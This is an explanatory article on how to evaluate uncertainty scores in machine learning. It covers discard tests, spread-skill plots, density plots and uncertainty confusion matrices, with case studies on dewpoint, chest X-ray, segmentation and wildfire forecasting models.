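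A high MF is harder to achieve with 200 fractions because the batches are smaller. Suppose a classifier makes 2,000 predictions and 5% of them are wrong. With 10 fractions, each batch contains 200 predictions and an average of 10 mistakes. With 200 fractions, each batch contains 10 predictions, and many batches have no mistakes. Removing a batch without mistakes raises the error rate as long as any mistakes remain, so even a good uncertainty score will have an MF well below 1. Both of these studies use a continuous error, the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), which reduces this effect, but small batches are still affected by chance.

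An MF of 1 is therefore weak evidence without the number of fractions. It is also not unusual: every Bayesian network in *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) reached it, for example. Haynes and colleagues recommend always using MF and DI together, because MF can be perfect even if the error falls by insignificant amounts, and one large drop can dominate DI. It also makes sense to look at the plot, where the order with an AUROC of 0.14 would be obvious, or to compute the area under it, which takes every point into account.

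### Four methods on two problems

Haynes and colleagues tried the test on four methods, first on synthetic data and then on a real forecasting problem. For the synthetic data, the network had to predict one number from another. The amount of random noise varied with the input, so a good uncertainty score should be high where the noise is strong.

Two of the methods train a network to output the parameters of a probability distribution instead of a single value. One uses the normal distribution, and the other uses SHASH, a more flexible distribution that can be skewed. The third method trains one network to produce a set of predictions whose spread matches that of the data. The fourth is Monte Carlo dropout, applied to a network trained only to minimize mean squared error.

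The real-world problem was to predict dewpoint, the temperature at which air becomes saturated with moisture, at 256 heights above the ground. Forecasters use such profiles to judge whether thunderstorms are likely. The network combined the output of a conventional weather model with satellite data. Haynes and colleagues compared its predictions with weather-balloon measurements over the central United States. They measured error as the root-mean-squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

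| Problem | Method | MF | DI | Spread-skill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Normal distribution | 1.0 | 0.185 | 0.77 |
| Synthetic | SHASH distribution | 1.0 | 0.187 | 0.76 |
| Synthetic | Set of predictions | 1.0 | 0.176 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic | Monte Carlo dropout | 0.3 | 0.019 | 0.36 |
| Dewpoint | Normal distribution | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Dewpoint | SHASH distribution | 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.98 |
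| Dewpoint | Set of predictions | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| Dewpoint | Monte Carlo dropout | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

On the synthetic data, the mean predictions of the four methods were almost equally good, each with a mean squared error about 84% to 85% lower than always predicting the average would give. This makes the comparison of DI fair. The four curves start from nearly the same error and have the same number of steps, so any difference in DI must come from the error on the most confident predictions.

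Dropout did much worse than the others. Discarding its most uncertain predictions usually raised the error (MF was 0.3), so its uncertainty score was misleading over most of the range. DI was still slightly positive because the error dropped sharply between discard fractions of 0.8 and 0.9. This brought the end of the curve just below its start, and DI depends only on those two points. From DI alone, a reader might have concluded that the dropout score was merely weak.

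On the dewpoint problem, by contrast, all four methods had a perfect MF, so MF could not distinguish them, but the error fell about a quarter as much with dropout as with the other three. All four had started from a similar RMSE, between 4.9 and 5.2 °C.

Haynes and colleagues expected dropout to do badly. Switching units off at random shows how much the network's predictions vary, which can reveal unfamiliar inputs, but a network trained only on squared error never learns how noisy the data are. They suggest a different training objective could fix this. The results are therefore good evidence against this common way of using dropout, but much weaker evidence against dropout in general.

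### Ranking and calibration in the same model

The last column of the table comes from the spread-skill plot, which tests calibration. The plot groups predictions by spread, which is the standard deviation the model gives for each prediction. Each group is a point, with its average spread on the horizontal axis and its RMSE on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, a group with an average spread of 3 °C also has an RMSE of 3 °C, and all the points lie on the diagonal. The spread-skill ratio is the average spread of all predictions divided by their RMSE. It should be 1, and a lower value means the model is overconfident.

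For dropout on the dewpoint problem, the ratio was 0.17. The RMSE was 4.92 °C, so the average spread was only about 0.8 °C. A forecaster who took the spread as the typical error size would underestimate the error by about 4 °C.

Yet the same dropout model had an MF of 1.0. Its spreads were far too small, and they were also poor at separating large errors from small ones. Multiplying all the spreads by about six would fix the first fault by bringing the ratio to 1, but it wouldn't change the discard curve or raise the DI of 0.09.

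Conversely, Haynes and colleagues say that a model can match the diagonal even if it cannot rank its own uncertainty. This is most plausible when the spreads hardly vary, for example if a model gives every forecast a spread equal to its overall RMSE. If the points lie on the diagonal across a wide range of spreads, the groups with larger spreads have larger errors, so the model ranks at least those groups correctly.

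### Rare storms

Haynes and colleagues also tested the method on a classification problem, predicting which pixels of a satellite grid around Taiwan would have thunderstorms an hour later. They compared dropout with quantile regression, in which a network predicts several percentiles of the storm probability. The error fell at 18 of 19 steps with dropout, for an MF of 0.947, and at all 19 with quantile regression. DI was 0.0030 for dropout and 0.0033 for quantile regression, so both measures slightly favour quantile regression.

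Storms occurred at fewer than 1% of pixels, which affects how to interpret a falling curve. Discarding the 10% of pixels with the highest dropout uncertainty reduced the share of storm pixels from 0.8% to 0.2%. Out of every 1,000 pixels, about 8 had storms, but the 900 remaining after the discard included only about 2, so the discarded tenth contained roughly three quarters of the storm pixels.

Discarding the most uncertain pixels would help if a human forecaster then looked at them, since they would contain most of the storms. But anyone who used only the network's confident predictions would have a low error mainly because the remaining pixels contain almost no storms. A discard curve for a rare event should therefore come with a second curve, like the one Haynes and colleagues provide, showing how many of the events are left.

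The models also gave strange results in individual cases, despite a nearly perfect MF. During Tropical Depression Luis in August 2018, both dropout and quantile regression gave a higher standard deviation for an area of strong storms than for an area of weak ones. Haynes and colleagues consider this the wrong way round, because weak storms are borderline cases and harder to identify. For quantile regression, the percentiles did show considerable uncertainty about the weak storms, but the standard deviation did not. A discard test evaluates one number per prediction, and that number may be a poor summary of what the model predicts.

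*Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) applies the test to a related problem, predicting where new thunderstorms will form over the US Great Plains up to an hour ahead. The methods include a Bayesian neural network and a set of 100 separately trained networks, with and without dropout. The uncertainty score is the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities. The error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if a storm forms and 0 if not.

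The error fell over most of the discard range at each lead time examined for all the Bayesian methods, among which the study counts the 100 networks. The study presents this as a sign that the uncertainty is "well-calibrated" and that it separates large errors from small ones. The falling curves support only the second claim.

In the spread-skill diagrams, both versions of the 100-network ensemble had clearly lower errors than the Bayesian network where the variance was below 0.001, while all the methods performed about equally at higher variances. A falling curve in the discard test would not show this difference on its own. The ensembles therefore did better in the cases where they were confident, which are the ones a forecaster would leave to the model. The ensemble with dropout also made the best forecasts overall, so dropout can be valuable when added to other methods, even though it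 did poorly alone in the experiments of Haynes and colleagues.

Brier scores also call for caution when events are rare, because the expected squared error depends on the predicted probability. If a predicted probability p is correct, the expected squared error is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for a storm probability of 1% and 0.25 for 50%. Any uncertainty score that is low when the model is nearly sure there will be no storm will therefore tend to produce a falling curve in the discard test. The quantity p(1 − p) is itself an uncertainty score that needs only one network, so it would make a natural baseline, much like the highest softmax probability in image classification.

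### When there are too many curves to plot

Looking at every curve becomes impractical in large comparisons. Belaid, Rabus and Hüllermeier (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification*, call the accuracy-rejection curve a well-established tool, but they evaluated several classifiers on 99 datasets. They therefore replaced each curve with Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, a single rank correlation between uncertainty and mistakes.

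Gamma uses the same pairs as AUROC and is usually calculated as (C − D)/(C + D), where C is the number of pairs in which the wrong prediction is more uncertain than the right one, and D is the number in which it is less uncertain. In the ten-prediction example, C is 17 and D is 4, so gamma is 13/21, or 0.62. Without ties, gamma equals 2 × AUROC − 1. With ties, this equality can fail because gamma leaves out tied pairs, while AUROC counts each as half.

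Belaid and colleagues used gamma to test pairwise classifiers, which judge whether two examples belong to the same class and combine many such judgements. For ordinary classifiers that output one set of probabilities, gamma was negative on 29% of the datasets, meaning that mistakes tended to have lower uncertainty than correct predictions. The pairwise versions reduced this to 5%. Unlike DI, gamma depends on the whole order of the predictions, and unlike MF, it doesn't depend on the step size. But it requires labelling each prediction right or wrong, so it cannot replace the discard test for forecasts such as dewpoint, where errors are measured in degrees.

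## Chest X-rays and uncertainty density plots

An uncertainty density plot shows how the uncertainty scores are distributed, with separate curves for wrong and correct predictions. AUROC and gamma reduce a whole test set to one number, and the discard test uses only the order of the scores. If the score is good, the curve for wrong predictions lies well to the right of the curve for correct ones.

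*Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning* (Ståhl, Falkman and colleagues, 2020) compared several uncertainty methods, partly by checking whether misclassified samples had higher uncertainty than correctly classified ones. The methods' scores were only weakly correlated, so a good plot for one method is little evidence about another.

In *Objective evaluation of deep uncertainty predictions for COVID-19 detection*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2022) drew such curves for networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They wanted to find doubtful images so that a doctor could give a second opinion. Their 522 images came from 391 people with COVID-19 and 131 without it. They trained on three quarters of the images and tested on the rest. Because they had so little data, they started from a network already trained on thousands of other chest X-rays.

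The study compared Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of 30 networks, and a combination of the two in which every ensemble member keeps dropout on. For all three methods, the uncertainty score was the entropy of the averaged probabilities. The dropout network correctly classified one X-ray of a person without COVID-19, with a score of 0.17, and misclassified another as COVID-19, with a score of 0.45.

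With all three methods, wrong predictions had a higher average uncertainty than right ones. The curves still overlapped, because the curve for right predictions had a long tail of high scores. Asgharnezhad and colleagues judged that the ensemble methods separated the curves best. They also found all three methods overconfident.

### Drawing the curves

The usual way to draw the curves is kernel density estimation, which puts a small bell-shaped bump on each score and averages the bumps. For n scores x₁ to xₙ, the height of the curve at u is

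f(u) = (1 / (nh)) Σ K((u − xᵢ) / h),

where K is the shape of the bump, usually the normal distribution, and h is its width, called the bandwidth. Dividing by n gives the curve an area of one, however many predictions it represents.

In the ten-prediction example, the three wrong predictions have scores of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, with a median of 0.70. The seven correct predictions have a median of 0.30. Many plots mark the medians with vertical lines. The medians are easier to compare than the peaks because the peaks depend on the bandwidth.

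The curve for the three errors has three separate peaks at a bandwidth of 0.05 but a single peak near 0.75 at a bandwidth of 0.2. Three errors are too few to trust either shape. Smoothing also puts about 4% of the area under the curve for the correct predictions below zero at a bandwidth of 0.1, although the uncertainty scores in the example cannot be negative. This matters in practice because accurate classifiers often have many scores close to zero.

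### From the gap to the AUROC

The AUROC depends on how the two curves overlap. The relationship is simple if both are normal distributions with the same standard deviation. Suppose their means are d standard deviations apart. The difference between a random wrong score and a random right one then has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive:

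AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Gap between means, in standard deviations | AUROC | Area the two curves share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 13% |

Even at an AUROC of 0.92, which Hendrycks and Gimpel would grade as excellent, the curves share about a third of their area.

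Real scores are rarely normally distributed, so the gap alone usually isn't enough to work out the AUROC. If the wrong prediction that scored 0.40 in the example had scored 0.05 instead, the medians would still be 0.70 and 0.30. But that mistake would be the least uncertain prediction, and the AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.62.

The visible gap also depends on the scale of the score. With two classes, entropy and one minus the highest probability rank predictions in the same order, so they give the same AUROC. But predictions with highest probabilities of 99% and 95% differ by only 0.04 on the second score, while their entropies, 0.08 and 0.29, differ by 0.21. A plot of entropy therefore spreads out the confident predictions and can make the groups look further apart.

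*Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares histograms of an entropy-based and a variance-based uncertainty score on two image datasets. The histograms for correct and incorrect predictions overlap less with the variance-based score. This is evidence that the score is better for detecting errors, but the study does not conclude that it represents uncertainty more faithfully, because the true uncertainties are unknown.

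### How the plot hides rare errors

Because both curves have an area of one, the plot looks the same whether 5% or 50% of the predictions are wrong. It is easy to read the higher curve as the more common outcome, but the chance of error at a given score also depends on the overall error rate e:

chance of error = e × f_wrong / (e × f_wrong + (1 − e) × f_right).

Here f_wrong and f_right are the heights of the two curves at that score. If 5% of predictions are wrong and the error curve is three times as high as the other, the chance of error at that score is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.95), or 13.6%. The error curve would have to be 19 times as high for a prediction to be as likely to be wrong as right.

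The problem is milder when errors are common. In the ten-prediction example, with a bandwidth of 0.1, the curve for errors is about twice as high at a score of 0.70 as the curve for correct predictions. Since 30% of all the predictions are wrong, a prediction with that score has a 46% chance of being wrong.

One solution is to multiply each curve by the number of predictions in its group, so that areas represent counts. The error curve may then be almost too flat to see, but this accurately reflects how rare errors are. Another solution is to plot, below the density curves, the error rate within each range of scores.

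### Cutting the score at 0.3

A doctor asked for a second opinion on an X-ray needs a decision about that X-ray rather than a curve, so Asgharnezhad and colleagues called a prediction uncertain if its entropy exceeded a threshold. They then counted four outcomes in an "uncertainty confusion matrix": uncertain and wrong, uncertain but right, certain but wrong, and certain and right. They consider certain but wrong the worst outcome.

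They calculated four measures from this matrix. Uncertainty sensitivity and uncertainty precision are the recall and precision of the error detector at this one threshold, and uncertainty specificity is the share of right predictions that are certain. Uncertainty accuracy is the share of all predictions that are either uncertain and wrong or certain and right. These were the results at a threshold of 0.3:

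| Method | Uncertainty accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 71.2% | 0.833 | 0.704 | 0.119 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 76.3% | 0.777 | 0.762 | 0.194 |
| Ensemble | 77.8% | 0.833 | 0.776 | 0.151 |

The published results are ratios, but a test set of 131 images, a quarter of the total, makes it possible to work out the likely counts. The following numbers reproduce the table almost exactly (the accuracy for dropout comes to 71.0%):

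| Method | Uncertain and wrong | Uncertain but right | Certain but wrong | Certain and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 5 | 37 | 1 | 88 |
| Ensemble with dropout | 7 | 29 | 2 | 93 |
| Ensemble | 5 | 28 | 1 | 97 |

If these counts are correct, the sensitivities are calculated from six errors for two of the methods and nine for the third. Five out of six is 83%, but the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 44% to 97%. The sensitivities are too imprecise to rank the three methods, and six errors are far too few to determine the shape of a density curve.

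A more basic flaw is that an ensemble can score higher on uncertainty accuracy by never calling a prediction uncertain. If this ensemble did so, its uncertainty accuracy would be 95.4%, much higher than the 77.8% in the table. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of any error detector for the same reason. Asgharnezhad and colleagues found that uncertainty accuracy rose as they raised the threshold, as one would expect if marking fewer predictions as uncertain improves the score.

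The ensemble can still be useful. It would send 33 of the 131 images to a doctor, including five of the six it misclassified. The error rate among the other 98 images would be 1.0%, compared with 4.6% for all 131. The doctor would check 28 images unnecessarily, or 5.6 for each mistake caught. A hospital might well accept that, but uncertainty accuracy gives an unnecessary check and a missed error the same weight.

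Precision also has to be compared with chance. The ensemble with dropout has the highest precision, at 0.194, but its classifier makes more mistakes, so its chance level is also higher. Its precision is 2.8 times that level of 6.9%, while the plain ensemble's lower precision of 0.151 is 3.3 times its chance level of 4.6%.

### The same flaw in street scenes

Mukhoti and Gal (2018), in *Evaluating Bayesian Deep Learning Methods for Semantic Segmentation*, had already proposed similar measures for networks that label each pixel of a street photograph as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They started from the requirement that a model should be accurate when it is confident, but may or may not be accurate when it is not confident.

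They divided the images into patches of 4 × 4 pixels. A patch counted as accurate if more than half of its pixels had the correct label, and as uncertain if its average uncertainty was above the mean for the validation images. They then calculated three measures:

- p(accurate | certain) is the share of certain patches that are accurate.
- p(uncertain | inaccurate) is the share of inaccurate patches that are uncertain, which corresponds to uncertainty sensitivity.
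- PAvPU, short for "Patch Accuracy vs Patch Uncertainty", is the share of all patches that are either accurate and certain or inaccurate and uncertain. It corresponds to uncertainty accuracy.

PAvPU fits the second requirement poorly. The requirement allows patches that are accurate but uncertain, yet such a patch lowers PAvPU as much as a confident mistake does.

Mukhoti and Gal's results for Monte Carlo dropout show how this can distort a comparison. They tried two uncertainty scores on the same network: the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information, the part of that entropy usually attributed to epistemic uncertainty. Switching from entropy to mutual information raised PAvPU from 0.786 to 0.827. But the share of inaccurate patches marked as uncertain fell from 90% to 67%, so about three times as many inaccurate patches went unmarked. PAvPU rose only because mutual information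 also marked fewer accurate patches as uncertain.

Judging from the published figures, this network was inaccurate on about 9% of the patches. Marking none of them as uncertain would therefore give a PAvPU of about 0.91, higher than either score achieved. Mukhoti and Gal note that PAvPU equals the share of accurate patches at the highest threshold, but they still treat a higher PAvPU as better.

The two conditional probabilities are more informative, especially across a range of thresholds. Mukhoti and Gal plotted all three measures this way and found that the dropout networks did better than an ordinary network. Calibration error barely distinguished the three networks they compared, with values between 0.016 and 0.018 after temperature scaling.

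The four-way table has since become common in medical imaging. *A review of uncertainty quantification in medical image analysis* (2023) presents it as a way to use uncertainty to detect errors, with predictions that are both uncertain and wrong as the true positives. Sensitivity and one minus specificity at a single threshold give one point on the ROC curve. That point is useful if a hospital will use that threshold. But if 0.3 was chosen for convenience, a comparison at that threshold can favour one method just because its entropies tend to be lower or higher.

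### Why a significant difference is not enough

Some researchers test whether the average uncertainty of wrong predictions differs significantly from that of right ones. *SGPMIL* (Lolos, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2025) does this for a network that classifies microscope slides of tissue. Doctors usually label each slide as a whole because it is so large, so the network divides the slide into patches and learns how much weight to give each one. It draws many random sets of these weights and uses the standard deviation of the resulting class probabilities as its uncertainty score.

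Lolos and colleagues drew box plots of this score for BRACS, a dataset of 547 breast-tissue slides in three categories, and PANDA, a dataset of 10,609 prostate biopsies in six grades. They left out two other datasets because the network made too few mistakes on them. On both BRACS and PANDA, the score differed significantly between right and wrong predictions (Welch's t-test, p < 0.05). They took this as a sign that the uncertainty estimates were "well-calibrated".

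Welch's test divides the difference between two means by its estimated standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂),

where m, s and n are the mean, standard deviation and size of each group. A large t is evidence that the means differ. But the denominator shrinks as the groups grow, so even a tiny difference becomes significant with enough data.

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, of which 500 are wrong, and the wrong ones are on average 0.1 standard deviations more uncertain. A t-test gives t of about 2.2 and p of about 0.03, so the difference is statistically significant. But if the uncertainty scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is only 0.53. Sending the most uncertain predictions to an expert would catch barely more errors than sending the same number chosen at random.

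A useful score can also fail the test when the model makes few errors. With six wrong predictions and 125 right ones, as in the X-ray study, a gap of one standard deviation between the mean uncertainties would just miss significance, even though it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. Asgharnezhad and colleagues describe uncertainty as "statistically higher" for wrong predictions, but the t-tests they report compare two ways of pretraining the network, not the uncertainties of right and wrong predictions.

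The t-test also can't establish calibration because, like the AUROC, it doesn't change when the uncertainty scores are rescaled. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the difference in means and its standard error by ten, so t stays the same. Lolos and colleagues measured the calibration of the class probabilities separately. On BRACS and PANDA, SGPMIL was about as well calibrated as the method it builds on and better calibrated than the other competitors.

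Other researchers have drawn similar conclusions from differences between groups. *FakeSpotter* (2026), about a tool for detecting misinformation, compares 29 texts with uncertain scores to 124 with confident ones. The uncertain texts had a significantly higher error rate (p = 0.0026), which the study calls evidence that the system is "calibrated". Comparing error rates is more useful than comparing mean uncertainties, because it shows what happens to people who rely on the scores. But it doesn't test whether any stated probability is correct.

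*Histo-MExNet* (2026) assesses "calibration quality" by the average confidence of right and wrong predictions. These two averages also roughly measure separation. If right predictions average 90% confidence and wrong ones 60%, the model is calibrated on average only if its accuracy matches its overall mean confidence, which also depends on how many predictions are wrong. Grefsrud and colleagues complain that researchers in the field disagree about basic terms, including uncertainty, and here the confusion about "calibration" leads to a wrong conclusion.

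### A second peak of confident errors

The main advantage of a density plot over a single number is that it can show different kinds of mistakes. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) studies a model for tasks where human annotators often disagree about the correct label. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, the model's mean uncertainty was 0.049 for correct predictions and 0.170 for wrong ones. The means are clearly separated, but the distributions also showed a small number of wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

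When the study divided the predictions further, false positives had a mean uncertainty of 0.199, and the model was almost always unsure about them. False negatives averaged 0.141, almost the same as the 0.140 for true positives. The uncertainty distributions of both these groups had two peaks, so their averages are misleading because many predictions are far from them. A reviewer who checked only uncertain predictions would catch most false positives but miss the false negatives in the lower peak.

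*Beyond Performance Metrics* (2026) examines a network that rates damage in brain scans on the Fazekas scale, from 0 to 3. Uncertainty was higher near the boundaries between neighbouring scores, where many scans are hard to classify. But some misclassified scans lay well inside the region of another score and had low uncertainty. Human raters had labelled the scans inconsistently, so some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels. The plot can't confirm whether a label is wrong, but it identifies which scans to re-examine.

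Two peaks can also simply reflect different kinds of cases in the data. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* reports two peaks for both correct and incorrect predictions on a wildfire dataset, and attributes them to the mix of summer and winter cases.

A peak of confident errors does not prove that a model is overconfident either. Suppose a calibrated model makes 900 predictions with a 2% chance of error and 100 with a 30% chance. It should make about 18 mistakes in the first group and 30 in the second. The error curve then has two peaks, and more than a third of the mistakes are in the confident one, even though every stated probability is correct. Calibration error would be close to zero, so it would not reveal the confident peak. Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* that averaging within bins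 can hide mistakes made with the same high confidence as correct predictions.

Current language models still make confident errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether texts contained false or unsupported statements and to give a probability for each verdict. For two OpenAI models, gpt-6-sol and gpt-6-luna, both correct and wrong verdicts fell most often in the highest confidence range, so discarding the less confident verdicts would leave many of the mistakes in place.

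Density plots can also show whether a more accurate model is less uncertain about its mistakes. *Multimodal physiological signal learning for clinical sleep respiratory event recognition* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares a new network for detecting breathing problems during sleep with a simpler one. The new network was more accurate, but it was less uncertain about its mistakes as well as its correct predictions. If a clinic switched networks and kept the old uncertainty threshold, a larger share of the remaining mistakes could fall below it. Qin and colleagues drew these plots for only one of their five test groups and treat them as qualitative evidence, so they would need to check the other groups before choosing a new threshold.

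## Wildfire forecasting: three tests applied to the same models

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* applies the discard test, density plots, AUROC and AUPRC to the same set of models, so it shows how far the tests agree. The models forecast whether a large wildfire will start the next day at a given place in the Mediterranean. Fire services could use such forecasts to decide where to send crews. Papoutsis, one of the researchers, argues in *AI for wildfire danger forecasting at different spatiotemporal scales* (2026) that better accuracy alone is not enough for this use.

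### The data and the models

Kondylatos, Prapas and colleagues (2023) assembled the data in *Mesogeos*, which covers weather, vegetation, terrain and signs of human activity for every square kilometre and day from 2006 to 2022. They counted only fires that burned more than 30 hectares. For each fire, they picked two non-fire cases with the same mix of land cover, all at least 62 km from any fire that started that day. The test set covers 2021 and 2022 and contains 1,369 fires and 2,738 non-fires.

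Fires are much rarer in reality, with about two million non-fire cases for each fire in the full dataset. The 62 km rule also leaves out places near a fire that could easily have burned but didn't, and these are probably among the hardest to forecast.

All the models are built on an LSTM, a type of network for sequences, which reads the previous 45 days of data. The researchers compared an ordinary network with four kinds that produce an uncertainty score:

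- The aleatoric-only network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each raw output instead of a single value. It draws 1,000 random values from these distributions and converts them to probabilities, whose variance is the score.
- Monte Carlo dropout makes 50 passes through one network.
- The ensemble has ten networks.
- Bayes by Backpropagation is the Bayesian network of Blundell and colleagues, with 50 draws of the weights.

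The researchers trained the last three both with and without the random outputs of the aleatoric-only network, which they call the aleatoric module. With the module, the score is the sum of two variances. The epistemic part measures how much the average prediction changes from one set of weights to another, and the aleatoric part measures how much the predictions vary for a given set of weights.

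| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.784 | 0.741 | 0.762 |
| Aleatoric-only | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Dropout with module | 0.787 | 0.755 | 0.771 |
| Ensemble with module | 0.787 | 0.768 | 0.777 |
| Bayesian with module | 0.753 | 0.820 | 0.785 |

Precision is the share of forecast fires that happened, recall is the share of real fires that the model forecast, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The Bayesian network has the highest F1, 2.3 percentage points above the ordinary network. However, Kondylatos and colleagues had already reached an F1 of 0.786 on the same test years with an ordinary LSTM that read 30 days of data. The case for the Bayesian network therefore depends more on its uncertainty scores than on its forecasts.

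### Discarding by loss and by F1

The researchers ran the discard test with ten discard fractions, first using the loss as the error measure. Removing the most uncertain 20% of forecasts reduced the average loss by these amounts:

| Model | With aleatoric module | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Dropout | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Ensemble | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The loss fell at every step for all six, so their monotonicity fraction was 1.0. The aleatoric-only network's loss fell at first but rose slightly at the later discard fractions.

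The size of these falls is hard to interpret. The discard improvement was 0.14 or 0.15 per step, which adds up to about 1.3 over nine steps. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Giving every case a one-in-three chance of fire would produce an average cross-entropy of only 0.64, so a sensible model's loss couldn't fall by 1.3.

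The likely explanation is that the researchers weighted the loss by burned area during training. The scheme of Kondylatos and colleagues weights each fire by the logarithm of the area it burned and gives a non-fire the same weight as the smallest fire. An equally bad forecast then counts about twice as much for a fire of 868 hectares as for a non-fire, and about three times as much for one of 50,000 hectares. If the discard test used the same weights, the curve would fall partly because the test was removing fires, which have larger weights.

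The researchers also ran the discard test with F1, which should rise as uncertain forecasts are discarded. The F1 of the Bayesian network with the module rose by 7.5 points when 20% of the forecasts were discarded, and reached 93.6% at 60%. At higher fractions it dropped steeply, as it did for all the dropout, ensemble and Bayesian models. The aleatoric-only network, which had the worst loss curve, had a more stable F1.

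The steep drop happened because few fires remained. F1 depends only on the fires found (TP), the false alarms (FP) and the fires missed (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

Correct forecasts of no fire don't appear in the formula. When nearly all the remaining cases are non-fires, a handful of mistakes can therefore ruin F1 even if almost every forecast is right. An invented example shows how large the effect is:

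| Forecasts kept | Fires among them | Found | Missed | False alarms | Error rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 820 | 180 | 270 | 15% | 0.78 |
| 300 | 100 | 97 | 3 | 0 | 1% | 0.98 |
| 300 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1% | 0.67 |

The last two rows have the same number of forecasts and the same number of mistakes. Both have a much lower error rate than the first row, but the last row has a lower F1 score than when nothing is discarded.

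*AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) distinguishes error measures that assign a loss to each prediction on its own from ranking measures such as AUROC, which depend on pairs of cases. For the first kind, the best order for discarding is from the largest loss to the smallest. For ranking measures, the effect of removing one case depends on which others remain. The paper shows that the choice of which forecasts to drop to improve a two-class model's AUROC depends partly on the share of negatives in the data. F1 isn't a ranking measure, but the effect of removing a case still depends on the others. AUPRC with fires as positives, which the wildfire researchers also tried, has a further problem, because its chance level equals the share of fires among the kept cases and falls as that share falls.

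Converting F1 to an error rate can still show that the Bayesian network's uncertainty score works. After discarding 60% of the test set, 1,643 forecasts remain. At most a third of them are fires, since the share of fires falls as more forecasts are discarded. An F1 of 93.6% then allows at most about 75 mistakes, an error rate of no more than 4.6%, compared with 15% for the full test set. Discarding fires can't by itself explain this drop. The network is wrong on 18% of fires and 13% of non-fires, so if the score were random within each class, discarding every fire would only lower the error rate to 13%.

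The researchers suggest that predictions for fires are more uncertain because the conditions that precede fires vary more. The uncertainty score itself may also contribute, because the variance of a probability with mean p can't exceed p(1 − p), which is about 0.02 when p is 0.02 and 0.16 when p is 0.8. If a network gives most non-fires a probability close to zero but seldom gives fires a probability close to one, its predictions for fires will tend to have higher variance.

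Classifiers in other fields also tend to reject the rarer class. *Training Private Models That Know What They Don't Know* (2023) reports an experiment that made one class rarer in two image datasets, keeping only 1% of its images in the most extreme version. A classifier with ordinary training, using softmax confidence as the score, accepted images from the rare class last. *Selective Prediction via Training Dynamics* (2022) cites evidence that selective prediction methods disproportionately reject minority groups, and treats this as a question of fairness.

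### Density plots for each class

The uncertainty density plots covered all the forecasts together, and fires and non-fires separately. For the ensemble and the Bayesian network, the curves for correct and incorrect forecasts were clearly separated, and the Bayesian network's errors formed a noticeable peak at high uncertainty.

The dropout and aleatoric-only networks tended to assign higher uncertainty to false alarms than to correct forecasts of no fire, but they assigned similar uncertainty to the fires they missed and the fires they predicted. A fire service could therefore use these uncertainty scores to filter out false alarms but not to find missed fires, which is arguably more important.

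For the aleatoric-only network, the combined curve for wrong forecasts had two peaks. The researchers estimate that the network did not assign high uncertainty to almost half of its wrong forecasts. They judged the dropout network even worse, because its curves for right and wrong forecasts overlapped heavily outside the non-fire class.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) later drew the same plots for a different network in *Trustworthy Data-Driven Wildfire Risk Prediction and Understanding in Western Canada*, using the 2023 and 2024 fire seasons as test data. Wrong forecasts were more uncertain than right ones in both classes. Epistemic uncertainty stayed low for non-fires, including false alarms, but was higher for missed fires. A cutoff on epistemic uncertainty alone would therefore catch missed fires better than false alarms, the reverse of the result for the dropout network in the Mediterranean.

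### Reading the AUPRC

The researchers also calculated an AUROC and an AUPRC for each score. The last column of the table is derived from the published precision and recall and does not appear in the study.

| Model | AUROC | AUPRC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric-only | 0.658 | 0.889 | 0.850 |
| Dropout | 0.723 | 0.942 | 0.851 |
| Dropout with module | 0.716 | 0.938 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.794 | 0.958 | 0.854 |
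| Ensemble with module | 0.785 | 0.956 | 0.853 |
| Bayesian | 0.781 | 0.955 | 0.852 |
| Bayesian with module | 0.809 | 0.960 | 0.850 |

For each real fire, a model with precision P and recall R averages 1 − R missed fires and R(1/P − 1) false alarms. For the Bayesian network with the module, that is 0.180 missed fires and 0.269 false alarms, or 0.449 mistakes per fire. There are three test cases for each fire, so the error rate is 0.449 / 3, or 15.0%, which is about 615 mistakes in the 4,107 test cases. The accuracy is therefore 85.0%.

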